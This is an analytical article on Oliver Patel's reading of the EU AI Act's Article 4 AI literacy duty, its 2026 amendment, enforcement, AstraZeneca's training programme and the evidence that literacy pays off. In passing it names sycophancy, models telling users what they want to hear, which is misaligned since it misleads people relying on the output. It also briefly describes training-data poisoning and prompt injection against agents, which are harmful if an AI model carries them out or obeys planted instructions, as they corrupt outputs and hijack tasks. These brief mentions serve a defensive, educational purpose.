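# Oliver Patel on AI literacy duties and staff training under Article 4 of the EU AI Act

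## What Article 4 requires, and how Patel reads its amendment

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act focuses mainly on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 4 sets a much less demanding duty that applies to almost every organisation that builds AI or uses it professionally. It concerns AI literacy, meaning roughly what people need to understand about the AI they work with. Organisations have had to comply since 2 February 2025. In July 2026 the EU softened the duty, so a company no longer has to ensure that its staff reach a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it must still take measures to support them in developing it.

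Oliver Patel, Head of Enterprise AI Governance at AstraZeneca, explains rules like Article 4 to the people who have to apply them. AstraZeneca is a pharmaceutical company with more than 95,000 employees. Patel is also a board member of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, and teaches the course for its AI Governance Professional certificate. According to the IAPP's profile *Oliver Patel, AIGP, CIPP/E*, he previously directed public policy at Holistic AI, an AI risk management company, led the British government's work on data adequacy agreements with the EU, and spent several years as a researcher at University College London. His newsletter, Enterprise AI Governance, had nearly 8,000 subscribers by April 2026. In the slides for a conference talk that month, *Frontier Challenges in Enterprise AI Governance* (Patel, 2026), he announced his book, *Fundamentals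 of AI Governance*, for release in September 2026. He marked the slides "personal views only" and told his audience to consult a qualified lawyer for legal advice. His reading of Article 4 is therefore a personal view, not AstraZeneca's position or a legal opinion. He designs company training using a framework he calls the Four Layers of AI Literacy, and he thinks that AI investments pay off only when the workforce can use the tools.

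### The duty as first written

Article 3(56) of the Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers providers, deployers and affected persons. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. Affected persons are the people an AI system is used on, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranks.

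The original Article 4 was a single sentence, and most of the difficulty lay in a few phrases. It applied to providers and deployers, with no exemption for small firms. A business that has never written software becomes a deployer once its employees use a purchased chatbot for work.

The duty covered staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf. In its May 2025 questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, the European Commission took "other persons" to mean people broadly under the organisation's remit, such as contractors, service providers or clients. Among employees, it meant anyone who deals directly with an AI system. The definition of AI literacy mentions affected persons, but Article 4 does not entitle them to training. The Commission thought the article would protect them indirectly, because trained staff apply the rest of the Act better.

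Organisations had to take measures to ensure literacy "to their best extent", so the duty was already one of effort. A company that tried hard but still had a few ill-informed employees could cite this wording in its defence. It had to aim for a "sufficient level" of literacy, but the Act never set a number, syllabus or test for this.

The rest of the sentence listed what an organisation had to weigh in deciding what its people needed: their technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they would use the system, and the people on whom they would use it. These factors make a single course for all staff hard to defend. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a model needs to understand how it might disadvantage some of them. The engineer who built the model may not need to be taught how it works but may need a good deal of instruction in the law. The Commission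 similarly said, in answer to a question, that staff with degrees in AI normally count as literate, but that an employer should still ask whether they know the risks of the particular systems in use and the legal and ethical issues those systems raise.

### What the Commission advised

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Act at EU level, declined to turn "sufficient level" into a standard, saying that the technology moves too fast and workplaces differ too much. It did set out a minimum in *AI Literacy*. An organisation should first give its people a general understanding of AI: what it is, how it works, which systems the organisation uses, and what their dangers and opportunities are. It should then consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, how risky its systems are, and what employees need to know about those risks. It should base the training on that analysis and adjust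 it for what different groups already know and for each system's sector and purpose.

The Commission asked for little proof of compliance. Employers do not have to measure what their employees know, and nobody needs a certificate; an internal record of training and other guidance is enough. Article 4 does not require an AI officer or a governance board either. Companies can look for examples in the AI Office's public collection of literacy programmes, though copying one brings no presumption of compliance.

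This guidance interprets the original wording and focuses most on explaining the phrase "sufficient level", which the EU has since removed from the law. Most of the guidance should still apply, because its four-step minimum is based largely on the factors about knowledge, context and affected people, which the EU kept almost unchanged in the new text.

### From "ensure" to "support"

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the Act easier to comply with. Its version of Article 4 would have shifted the duty from companies to the Commission and the member states, which would "encourage" providers and deployers to take literacy measures. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's briefing, concluded that literacy would stop being a legal obligation.

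The member states disagreed. Stieffatre, in *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, reported that Malta, Belgium, Spain and France wanted the responsibility to stay primarily with suppliers and deployers, and that several governments asked for a more precise definition of AI literacy. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, nonetheless kept the Commission's shift of responsibility to public authorities in its position of 13 March 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Council added a paragraph recalling that providers and deployers of high-risk systems have training and competence obligations elsewhere in the Act.

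On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to put the duty back on companies but ask less of them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations would have to support the improvement of their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. Parliament also wanted the Commission to issue practical guidance.

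Patel covered this stage the week after the vote. *EU AI Act Amendments Cheat Sheet* (Patel, 2026), an edition of his newsletter, condenses more than 180 pages of negotiating texts into one graphic that compares the three institutions' positions with the existing law in eight areas. In the accompanying text, Patel writes about literacy only that Parliament was "ostensibly more supportive" than the Council and the Commission of keeping a broad and explicit obligation. The law firms' accounts support this, since Parliament was the only one of the three that wanted companies themselves to remain bound. But his sentence omits that Parliament's version also lowered the standard, so someone who read only that sentence might have expected the old duty to survive intact if Parliament won.

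Patel found it "telling" that the EU was already making substantive changes to a law that did not yet fully apply. He thought this showed how difficult it was to regulate AI as early as the EU did, and that pressure was growing inside the EU to make life easier for businesses. He also observed that the Council and Parliament had both scaled back some of the Commission's more ambitious simplifications. On AI literacy, this is much more true of Parliament than of the Council.

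Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in the early hours of 7 May 2026, Bracy reported for the IAPP in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. In *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes*, the news service MLex listed literacy among the easier points. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) was the result. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July 2026.

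Under the final Article 4, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people as before, taking the same factors into account. Under a new sentence, they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. The second paragraph requires the Commission and the member states to help them, particularly small and medium-sized firms, and requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance. The third requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and the member states on applying the Act, to adopt recommendations with common objectives for promoting literacy.

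Parliament's approach won. The new duty is softer than the old one but is still a duty, which some summaries of the reform could obscure. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls it an obligation of means, a legal term for a duty to act without a duty to achieve a particular outcome, and contrasts it with a purely voluntary model. The recital that explains the change has wording that supports both readings. Its drafters reasoned that a stringent obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and especially burdened smaller firms. They also wrote that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of regulation and sanctions, which sounds voluntary, but in the next sentence they wrote that the amended article should "require" companies to act.

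How much the amendment changed is debatable. The old duty was already one of effort, since it applied "to their best extent", and the Commission had already told employers that they did not need to measure anyone's knowledge. The new sentence about individual levels mostly writes that guidance into law. The larger change is the loss of a sufficient level of literacy as the benchmark. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether a company had done its best and whether the resulting level of literacy was sufficient for the work. Now it can ask whether the company took measures, whether those measures help people to learn, and whether the company took account of who its people are and what they use AI for. This makes a thin programme easier to defend, but having no programme remains indefensible.

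### Two workplaces

In *AI Literacy*, the Commission says that an employer whose copywriter drafts advertising text with ChatGPT has to comply, and that staff should learn about specific risks such as hallucination, the tendency of these systems to state falsehoods fluently and confidently. The amendment keeps this employer in scope, because the company is still a deployer and the copywriter is still staff using an AI system on its behalf. It does change how much the employer has to show. For a low-risk tool like this one, a short briefing on invented product claims and how to check for them, with a note of who attended, is probably enough. If the copywriter still publishes a false claim, that alone does not put the employer in breach, because the employer never had to guarantee the copywriter's competence.

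A company that only tells its staff to read the manual is in a weaker position, though less clearly so than in 2025. The Commission considered that relying on a system's instructions for use, or asking staff to read them, might in many cases be "ineffective and insufficient". Under the old wording, that was close to a finding of breach, since an ineffective measure can hardly ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Under the new wording, the company could argue that reading a manual supports the development of literacy to some degree. This argument is strongest where experienced staff use a simple tool with a good manual. The factors that survived the amendment weaken it, because an identical instruction to everyone takes no account of what different people know, or of the customers or patients on whom they will use the system. A manual also describes only one product, and will rarely explain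 what the company uses AI for or when an employee should distrust the output. The examples that the Commission must now publish may settle when telling staff to read the manual is enough.

For high-risk systems the manual is plainly not enough, and the reason lies outside Article 4.

### The separate duty under Article 26

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems, among other things, to entrust human oversight to people with the competence and training to exercise it. In its answers on literacy, the Commission relied on this article to conclude that measures beyond instructions for use are necessary. Under Article 4, an employer must now help its staff in general become more literate, but need not guarantee that any one of them does. Article 26 applies to the specific people assigned to oversight, so an employer who puts an untrained person in charge of overseeing a recruitment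 system breaches it, however good the company-wide course may be.

The Digital Omnibus kept this duty but postponed it. Article 26 would have applied from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU's product safety laws. Patel counted 16 additional months for companies to prepare for the Annex III rules. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

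The final article omits the Council's paragraph referring readers from Article 4 to these high-risk training duties. The omission has no legal effect on Article 26, which binds deployers independently of Article 4, but someone who reads only the new Article 4 could conclude that EU law never requires a particular person to be competent. The amending regulation partly compensates by adding Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

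### Who enforces Article 4, and with what penalties

National market surveillance authorities, which each member state appoints to police the Act, are the main enforcers of Article 4. The Commission's answers give the start of their supervision as 2 August 2026 in one place and 3 August in another. The amended article took effect on 27 July, so the stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of literacy ended no more than a week before authorities were due to begin supervising it. It is unclear whether an authority could still pursue a company for neglecting the old duty between February 2025 and July 2026. When asked in 2025 whether penalties could be backdated to 2 February of that year, the Commission mentioned only the Act's prohibitions and promised coherent application.

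The size of any penalty is uncertain too. Article 99 of the Act sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of a list of other obligations. As the company Provimedia explains in *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act*, Article 26 is in the second group and Article 4 is in neither, so warnings of a €35 million fine for missing staff training are wrong. A breach can still have consequences, because Article 99(1) obliges every member state to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. As amended, it allows for warnings and other non-monetary measures alongside fines. The penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and must take account of the interests of small and medium-sized firms. The penalty for a literacy failure can therefore differ from one country to the next.

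Some national appointments were also late. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and single points of contact. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states.

The amendment may have exposed one group of companies to fines under EU law for breaching Article 4. The Commission wrote in 2025 that the AI Office would not enforce Article 4. Under the amended Article 75, however, the AI Office alone supervises certain systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into the very largest online platforms and search engines. It can fine the operators it supervises at the €15 million or 3% level for infringing "any applicable provision" of the Act, expressly including provisions not listed in Article 99. Read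 literally, that includes Article 4. A developer that sells a chatbot running on its own model could therefore be fined for neglecting its staff's AI literacy, although EU law prescribes no such fine for a bank or hospital that only uses the chatbot. National authorities still supervise ordinary deployers like these.

Enforcement against ordinary employers is likely to begin with an incident. The Commission said that a penalty is more likely where someone can prove that an incident resulted from a lack of training or guidance. It also said that any sanction must be proportionate and reflect the gravity of the infringement and whether it was intentional or negligent. A person who suffers harm may also be able to sue under national law, although the Act creates no right to compensation. In either situation, the internal record that the Commission described as optional is the obvious evidence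 that a company took measures.

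## How Patel would train different groups of staff

Before the Article 4 duty took effect, Patel advised companies against assigning one online course to everybody. In *10 AI Governance predictions for 2025*, Patel (2024) expected AI literacy to become a core part of companies' AI strategies and wrote that, to be effective, it would "have to go beyond generic company training". His reasons for companies to act were the February 2025 deadline and, perhaps more importantly in his view, getting value from the AI they had paid for. He thought good tools alone wouldn't be enough to raise productivity, and that employees also had to learn how to use AI in their own work and how people and AI work best together.

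He did not explain there what is wrong with generic training. *Seven tactics for overcoming AI training obstacles*, from ISACA, an association of IT audit and governance professionals, gives a plausible reason. A single general course can ignore the needs of particular employees and the gap between beginners and people who already know the basics. This is practical advice rather than a research finding, but it fits the factors that employers must weigh under Article 4.

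### The Four Layers of AI Literacy

Patel's alternative is his Four Layers of AI Literacy. In the predictions, he promised to explain the framework thoroughly in a later edition of his newsletter. He was still using it in his April 2026 keynote, where one slide is titled with its name, but the text on that slide explains why literacy matters commercially and doesn't include the layers. Reletter's *Enterprise AI Governance*, a directory entry for the newsletter, lists the five latest editions as of about June 2026, and none of them is about the framework.

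Neither the predictions nor the keynote slides explain what each layer teaches, who it is for or how it builds on the others. The word "layers" suggests a common base with more specialised training on top, but many training schemes are structured that way. His book is an obvious place to look for a full account.

In the keynote, Patel said that the wider workforce has little understanding of the limitations of the generative models it uses. He listed hallucination, non-determinism (the same prompt can produce different answers), sycophancy (a model tends to agree with its user) and gaps in what a model knows or can keep track of. He also wants employees to know which tools and data sources the company has approved, and how everyday use of AI can create legal, regulatory or ethical risks.

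Some of this is more useful to ordinary staff than the rest. To show how little people know, Patel cited a 2025 experiment by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, who made language models produce gibberish by planting about 250 documents in their training data. An office worker can do nothing about a model's training data, but one who knows about sycophancy can at least ask a question without giving away the answer they hope for.

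### Training at AstraZeneca

AstraZeneca's training is better documented than Patel's framework. In AI Unscripted's podcast interview *AI Governance in Pharma with Oliver Patel*, Patel described five pillars of the company's AI governance: policies and standards, risk assessment, tracking AI projects, keeping up with regulation, and training the workforce. He called training the most important. He said large companies have used AI for decades, but every employee has had access to it since ChatGPT, so AI governance is now mostly about managing change. When a company gives up on generative AI because it sees no benefit, he suspects the problem lies more with people than with the technology.

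In The Road to Accountable AI's *Oliver Patel* (2025), a podcast interview released on 13 November, Patel also gave a legal reason for training: literacy is one of the pillars of AI governance that are essential for compliance because the AI Act incorporates them. Six days later, the Commission proposed removing the literacy duty from companies.

The company's main programme is called Thriving in the Age of AI. According to Pharma IQ's *Oliver Patel*, a conference organiser's announcement of his talk on the programme, it moved the emphasis from technical skills to critical thinking about the impact of AI. Employees discussed AI's opportunities, risks and ethics with one another and with experts. The announcement is promotional, but the training it describes is roughly what Patel had asked for in his predictions. Brian Dummann, AstraZeneca's chief data officer, gave a similar account in CDO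 Magazine's *What's Next for Healthcare AI* (2025), saying that people learn about hallucination, regulation and what AI can and cannot do.

The programme has Bronze, Silver and Gold levels. In November 2025 Dummann said that AstraZeneca was designing a fourth level, Platinum, with outside organisations for particular functions such as project management. None of these accounts connects the levels with Patel's Four Layers, and it is unclear how much of the programme Patel designed. The company's learning and data teams also speak for it.

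Dummann was proud that the programme was optional, and called it the most popular non-mandatory training in the company's history. But by April 2026, all staff above a certain grade had to reach at least Silver, according to QOSHE's *How AstraZeneca’s 17,000 AI-certified employees are helping it reach a ‘stretch goal’* (2026).

Participation grew quickly at first. HR Grapevine's *Marc Howells* (2024) reported 8,000 learners on AI, and Pharma IQ's announcement mentioned 12,000 employees. Dummann reported that more than 17,000 had a certificate and expected more than a third of the company to have one by the end of 2025, where a third of 95,000 employees is nearly 32,000. But in April 2026 the chief financial officer, Aradhana Sarin, still put the number at more than 17,000, or about 18% of the workforce. Either growth had slowed sharply or she was using an old figure.

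All these numbers count people who took part or finished. They don't measure whether someone with a Silver certificate would notice an invented statistic in a report. The programme's awards don't show this either. AstraZeneca won gold for Team of the Year and Innovation at the Learning Awards, but the judges of the team award look at a team's impact on its organisation and its contribution to business goals, according to Learning News' *Learning Team of the Year*.

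The difficulty extends beyond AstraZeneca. The think tank interface recommends against introducing a certification for AI literacy until there is a validated way to measure it, because certification could become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. That recommendation concerns a common standard that employees could take from one employer to another, but the same problem affects a company's internal badges.

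Reports of time saved are a poor substitute. The British government's *Supporting case studies what works for AI upskilling in the UK* describes one organisation's pilot with about 2,000 employees, in which users reported saving up to four hours a week. The users estimated this themselves, and employees can also save time by no longer checking the output.

Certificates and attendance lists may well be enough for compliance, but an employer who wants to know whether the training worked has to test staff on tasks closer to their jobs. One inexpensive way is to plant a mistake in a realistic task and see who finds it.

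### Deciding who learns what

Tom Carter, who writes the newsletter AI: The New Frontier, proposed dividing staff into three tiers in an expanded reply to one of Patel's LinkedIn posts. His *AI Governance at the Speed of Change* calls the model "layered AI literacy". The tiers are Carter's own, though the name makes them easy to mistake for Patel's. All staff get a shared baseline of awareness. Senior leaders and control functions, such as HR and legal, need deeper competence. Technical and governance staff need specialist skills.

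Carter and Patel both reject the idea that everyone needs technical expertise, and both want controls on AI systems alongside training. Carter also argued that downgrading Article 4 would change little in practice, because staff cannot oversee a system or respond to an incident unless they understand how the system fails. An advantage of his scheme is that an employer can use it to work out roughly who belongs where. AstraZeneca's levels mostly describe how far somebody has progressed, and training for particular functions was planned only for the top. An employee could therefore climb several levels without studying the tool they use every day.

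Starting with the basics and specialising later is nonetheless common. KPMG, another of the British case studies, began with AI literacy and building trust, then moved to role-specific uses, and the US Department of Labor recommends the same order to workers. This order does little harm if the role-specific training comes soon. A recruiter who already ranks applicants with AI needs that training more than the basics.

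*Why You Need to Build AI Literacy Now*, from the research and consulting firm Gartner, divides the subject matter, rather than the staff, into four categories: foundations, value, engineering and governance. This suits people whose needs vary by subject. A director may need a lot of training in governance and almost none in engineering, which a single scale from basic to advanced cannot show.

### An illustration with four employees

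The following hypothetical example draws on Patel's advice but is not his. A furniture retailer employs a marketing assistant who uses a chatbot, a recruiter who uses a candidate-ranking tool, an engineer who builds AI systems and a director who approves them.

The marketing assistant writes product descriptions. She needs to know that the chatbot may invent a fire-safety rating, and that it may well agree with her if she suggests a wrong one. She also needs to know not to paste customer lists or unreleased prices into unapproved public tools. An hour is probably enough if the trainer uses the assistant's own drafts. The Department of Labor suggests a good exercise for beginners, in which they try an AI tool on a routine task and compare the output with how they would normally do the work. The trainer could add a product description with two false claims for her to find. The company should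 record the date, what the session covered and whether she found them.

The recruiter's mistakes can keep other people from getting a job. On AI Unscripted, Patel named recruitment as a setting where being able to explain what a model does is critical, and said that a company using an unexplainable one would probably be in legal difficulty. The recruiter has to know what information the tool uses, which applicants it might treat unfairly, when to overrule it and whom to tell. A general course on bias won't teach him this, so he needs training on the tool itself. He could rank thirty old applications by hand before looking at the tool's ranking, then try to explain the largest differences. Some may come from the tool's faults and others from his own. The company should keep his results and a note of his responsibility for oversight, because an attendance list would be weak evidence of the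 competence that Article 26 will require of him.

The engineer is more likely to need training in law and security than an introduction to machine learning. If a manager asks her for a feature that reads employees' moods from video calls, she should recognise before building it that the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace, with narrow exceptions. If she builds agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, she also needs to understand prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. Patel's safeguards for agents include human approval of certain actions, limits on tools and data, logs, and a way to stop the agent. She could spend half a day with a lawyer and a security specialist, applying these safeguards to a system she is working on. The lawyer would benefit too, since Patel tells governance staff to learn the language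 of data science. A useful record of the training would list her existing qualifications, the legal topics covered and any changes she made to the design.

On the Commission's reading, Article 4 may not cover the director, because he might only sign the approval and never deal directly with the system. Leaving him out would still be unwise, because he decides which systems the other three work with. He needs to ask what a system is for, whom it affects, how well it performed in tests, who will oversee it and how to turn it off, and be willing to refuse if the answers are poor. He doesn't need to be good at writing prompts. He could train by deciding on two proposals, one of which has a serious gap. Afterwards, minutes of his real approvals that include his questions and reasons are a better record than a certificate.

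Job titles are a reasonable basis for planning training, but they become unreliable when people change how they use AI. If the marketing assistant uses a no-code tool to build an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds, she now needs part of the engineer's training, even though her title is the same. An HR colleague who only uses the chatbot to reword letters needs little more training than the marketing assistant originally did, yet Carter's tiers would put that colleague in the deeper course. AstraZeneca's Silver requirement has a similar weakness, because a person's grade reflects their seniority rather than what they do with AI.

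Patel's other advice suggests that he would take this objection seriously. He wants governance to be proportionate to risk, and says that the right model for a task depends on the use case. He also predicted that non-technical employees would soon be able to train their own AI models and connect them to email and calendars, and wrote that meaningful literacy would then be "non-negotiable". It is unclear whether his Four Layers follow people's roles or their use of AI. An employer can avoid much of the problem by making training a condition of access, so that anyone who wants the agent-building tool first takes the course on agents, whatever their job.

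## Patel's case that literacy underpins responsible AI use

Patel would want companies to train their staff even if the EU repealed Article 4. He argues that giving employees AI tools won't bring a meaningful return until their literacy turns into fluency, his word for the ability to use AI well at work. He also argues that once employees can build their own assistants and agents, no central team can review everything they do, so they have to recognise the risks themselves. Evidence for one of these arguments is not evidence for the other, because an employee can be very productive with a chatbot while pasting customer records into it.

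### Whether tools alone produce value

In his April 2026 keynote, Patel told companies, "If your workforce doesn't know how to use AI, you won't achieve ROI" (return on investment). The literal claim is hard to dispute, since nobody gains much from a tool they can't use. It is more interesting if it means that ordinary employees who are left to work AI out for themselves will produce little of value with it.

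Some evidence counts against Patel's case. DataCamp's *The State of Data & AI Literacy* (2026), the source of his main statistic on literacy, cites two studies of workers who used AI. Customer service staff with access to generative AI became 15% more productive, and software developers using Copilot submitted 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes). DataCamp presents these results as consistent with the gains that business leaders expect from AI literacy. As DataCamp describes them, though, both figures measure the effect of having an AI tool rather than the effect of understanding it.

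Patel could reply that these jobs suit the tools unusually well. A developer finds out fairly quickly whether code runs, while someone in finance with a general chatbot first has to work out what to use it for. One leader in DataCamp's survey complained that "nobody actually knows a use for it".

Poor returns may also come from the tools themselves. An article in Fortune (2025) put the success rate of company-approved AI tools in production at 5%, against 40% for consumer tools like ChatGPT, and gave this as one reason why employees use AI without permission. Its evidence on hidden use came from detection models belonging to the writer's company, so the writer may have a commercial interest. But if the figures are roughly right, some employees who ignore the official tool are already using AI well, and more training on that tool won't help them.

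### "The only way" to a return

Patel calls literacy "the driving force behind AI fluency", and fluency "the only way" to a meaningful return on AI investments. Mączyńska, writing about universities in *Teaching in the AI Era*, partly agrees with him on the link between literacy and fluency. She says that using AI tools well requires an understanding of how generative AI works, which makes literacy a prerequisite for fluency but not necessarily its driving force. Another leader in DataCamp's survey described professionals who know AI concepts but struggle to find places to apply them. These professionals are literate in Patel's sense but not fluent, and practice on their own work would probably help them more than another explanation of how models work.

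The claim that only fluent companies can profit from AI is true by definition if fluency means using AI well and using it well means using it profitably. Patel's slides don't include a separate measure of fluency, such as whether employees choose suitable tasks and catch errors, which would be needed to test the claim against companies' returns.

He also makes literacy only one of his ten pillars of enterprise AI governance. The others are:

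- policies and standards
- regulatory compliance
- risk assessments
- procurement and the management of third-party risk
- an operating model with oversight
- assurance, audit and performance indicators
- an inventory of AI systems
- technical guardrails and tooling
- streamlined digital governance

This doesn't strictly contradict "the only way", because the pillars are a plan for governing AI and the slogan is about making money from it. Fluency could also be necessary for a return but not sufficient. A company with fluent staff may still earn little if it has no lawful way to use its customer data.

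The slogan is harder to reconcile with other things Patel said in the same talk. He told his audience of information managers that an organisation's own data was becoming "the primary way" to maximise the value of AI. He also said the core purpose of agents is to take the human out of the loop. A company can profit from an agent that processes invoices overnight even if most employees never learn to use AI, provided that the people who design and supervise the agent are competent.

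Management matters too. Whittle, an adviser quoted in Melbourne Business School's *How executives can develop AI literacy*, concludes from research on large companies that leadership skills such as change management, culture and governance matter most. Cambridge Advance Online similarly advises leaders to understand how their business makes money and how information moves through it before they change how people work. Patel himself says that AI governance is change management, so he would probably agree with much of this. His claim would be more defensible if it said only that companies need fluent staff to profit from the tools that staff use directly.

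### The DataCamp survey

Patel writes on a slide that organisations with mature AI literacy programmes are twice as likely to report positive returns on AI. The figure comes from a survey for DataCamp, which sells online courses in data and AI. YouGov conducted it between December 2025 and February 2026, questioning 517 leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom. About seven in ten were directors, vice-presidents or top executives. All worked for organisations with at least 500 people, in finance and insurance, manufacturing, healthcare and pharmaceuticals, or technology. The survey therefore provides little evidence about small firms, whose burdens were one reason the EU softened Article 4.

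The table shows the answers about returns. DataCamp published the figures in the first two columns. The last column is an estimate for everyone else, based on the 35% of leaders who reported a programme for all employees.

| Return on AI so far | All leaders | Leaders with a mature data literacy programme | Everyone else (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant positive | 21% | 42% | 10% |
| Moderate positive | 42% | 39% | 44% |
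| No positive return | 17% | 11% | 20% |

Patel's summary differs from these results in two ways. Only *significant* positive returns doubled. If moderate returns are included, the share rises from 63% to 81%. The programmes also taught data literacy, according to DataCamp's full report. Its press release, *Companies Are Investing in AI, But Their Workforces Aren’t Ready* (2026), calls them "data and AI literacy" programmes, which may explain Patel's description. A data literacy course might cover AI, but it could also be mostly about reading charts.

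However, the published comparison understates the difference, because "all leaders" includes those with mature programmes. By the estimate in the table, leaders with such a programme were about four times as likely as other leaders to report significant returns. But about half of the leaders without one still reported some positive return, which doesn't fit the idea that an untrained workforce means no return.

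The correlation is large, but its cause is unclear. Training may have raised returns, or companies that were already doing well with AI may have had more money for training. Good management or good data could also have led to both, especially since the programmes were about data. Each leader also rated both the programme and the returns, so optimistic leaders may have rated both highly. Jonathan Cornelissen, DataCamp's chief executive, nonetheless said in the press release that failing to invest in workforce skills "will limit the return on AI". DataCamp has an obvious interest in that conclusion, as does Patel, who also offers training. DataCamp's report advertises its courses beside the skill gaps it describes.

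The survey better supports Patel's argument about the quality of training. About four in five leaders said their organisation offered some AI training, yet 59% saw an AI skills gap. Some complained of too few hands-on projects (24%) or a lack of courses tailored to people's roles (23%). This fits Patel's objection to generic courses, but it also fits DataCamp's sales pitch.

The survey has less on responsible use. Half of the leaders thought training had significantly improved or completely transformed regulatory compliance, but this is their impression. The published results don't show whether trained employees catch more of an AI system's mistakes. An employer could find out by training a randomly chosen half of a department first, then comparing how many errors each half catches and how often each rejects a correct answer. Tracking rejected correct answers matters because a course could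 simply teach people to distrust everything.

### When any employee can build an agent

Patel's argument about risk starts from what he calls AI democratisation, the spread of AI tools, and of the power to build them, from technical teams to all employees. He distinguishes six degrees:

1. Employees have no direct access to AI, which only technical teams use.
2. They have one approved chatbot with limited features, for questions and personal productivity.
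3. They have several AI tools with a wider range of features.
4. They can create assistants for their own role or tasks, using their own instructions and data.
5. They can build applications with little or no code, connect them to business data and share them across the organisation.
6. They can deploy agents that retrieve data and carry out tasks semi-autonomously across company systems.

The later degrees carry more risk. An employee who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may notice it before she sends it to anyone. If she builds a faulty application, every colleague who uses it can get the same wrong answer. An agent may act on a wrong answer before anyone has read it.

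In a podcast discussion summarised in Law://WhatsNext's *AI Governance*, Patel argued that a committee can't review every use of AI in a company when anyone can create AI capabilities in seconds. He thought the real work was in education and literacy, so that people could make good decisions on their own. A committee could have thousands of AI agents to review. *How to Enable DIY AI Agents*, a page by the IT services company Cloud Direct, reports that staff at the technology investor Prosus built 90% of its 4,000 agents. At an hour each, one reviewer would need about two years to check those 3,600 agents once, and staff could change any of them after the check.

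But a company can speed up central review without leaving every decision to employees' judgement. AstraZeneca itself has tried this. According to CDO Magazine, its AI Accelerator brings technology, legal, compliance and governance teams together, aiming to finish in hours or days what used to take weeks or months. Microsoft recommends sorting projects by risk. Employees can build low-risk agents without requesting approval for each idea, because the platform limits what data those agents can reach and how widely people can share them. The central team then has time for agents connected to important systems.

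Patel's conclusion is therefore too broad. Employees don't have to assess every risk, but they must notice when a project has stopped being low-risk. Someone who builds an assistant to summarise her own notes may later use it on a folder of personnel files. Unless the platform detects the change, she is the only person who knows that the assistant now needs a review.

Patel's "3 Gs" for governing democratised AI are guidance, green light and guardrails. He wants employees to know the everyday risks (guidance) and which tools and data are approved (green light). Guardrails are technical controls inside the approved platforms that monitor inputs and outputs, flag risks and track uses. Literacy belongs mainly under guidance, though a list of approved tools does little good if nobody knows about it. Asked what makes it hard for employees to learn to use AI, DataCamp's respondents reported difficulties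 in all three areas: 32% chose a lack of formal training, 30% unclear guardrails and 19% trouble finding the approved tools.

### Why not ban it

Patel opposes companies trying to avoid all this by giving employees no AI. In a newsletter edition from about May 2026, listed on Reletter as *Banning AI is not an effective AI policy*, he criticises organisations that still respond to AI with "severe or disproportionate restrictions". In his keynote, he argued that avoiding AI can be the riskier choice.

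There is also a practical case against bans. According to a text on the website of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a ban may drive staff to use AI "under the radar". The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, cites a 2024 Software AG survey of 6,000 knowledge workers, in which half used unapproved AI tools and 48% said they would not stop even if their employer banned AI. People don't always do what they tell a survey, and a ban might still change the behaviour of many of the others. The ICO text is more cautious than Patel's title. It accepts that the risks of staff using AI will outweigh the benefits for some organisations, and objects to relying on a blanket ban "in isolation". Even an employer with good reason for a ban would have to explain it, and that explanation is a form of AI literacy training.

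### Three objections

One objection is that "AI literacy" is too vague to guide teaching. Getting Smart's *Why the Difference Between AI Literacy and AI Fluency Matters*, an article about schools, describes definitions that seem to change every month and the difficulty of telling literacy apart from fluency. A training manager who can't say what a literate employee does differently will also struggle to write a course. Patel could reply that a company can teach people about known faults in the tools they use, such as hallucination and sycophancy, without settling the definition. This works for designing a course, but it doesn't support the general claim that literacy drives returns. To test that claim across companies, researchers would need literacy to mean much the same thing in each of them.

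Training can also shift responsibility from employers to workers. After an accident, a company can use the attendance list to blame the employee for not knowing better. But 35% of the leaders in DataCamp's survey said a lack of time or competing priorities was an obstacle to improving skills, so some employees may get the responsibility without the time to learn. *AI Literacy Was Never Enough*, a newsletter essay, argues that the missing skill is managing an organisation where staff use unapproved tools and data moves out of sight, and that companies don't budget to teach it.

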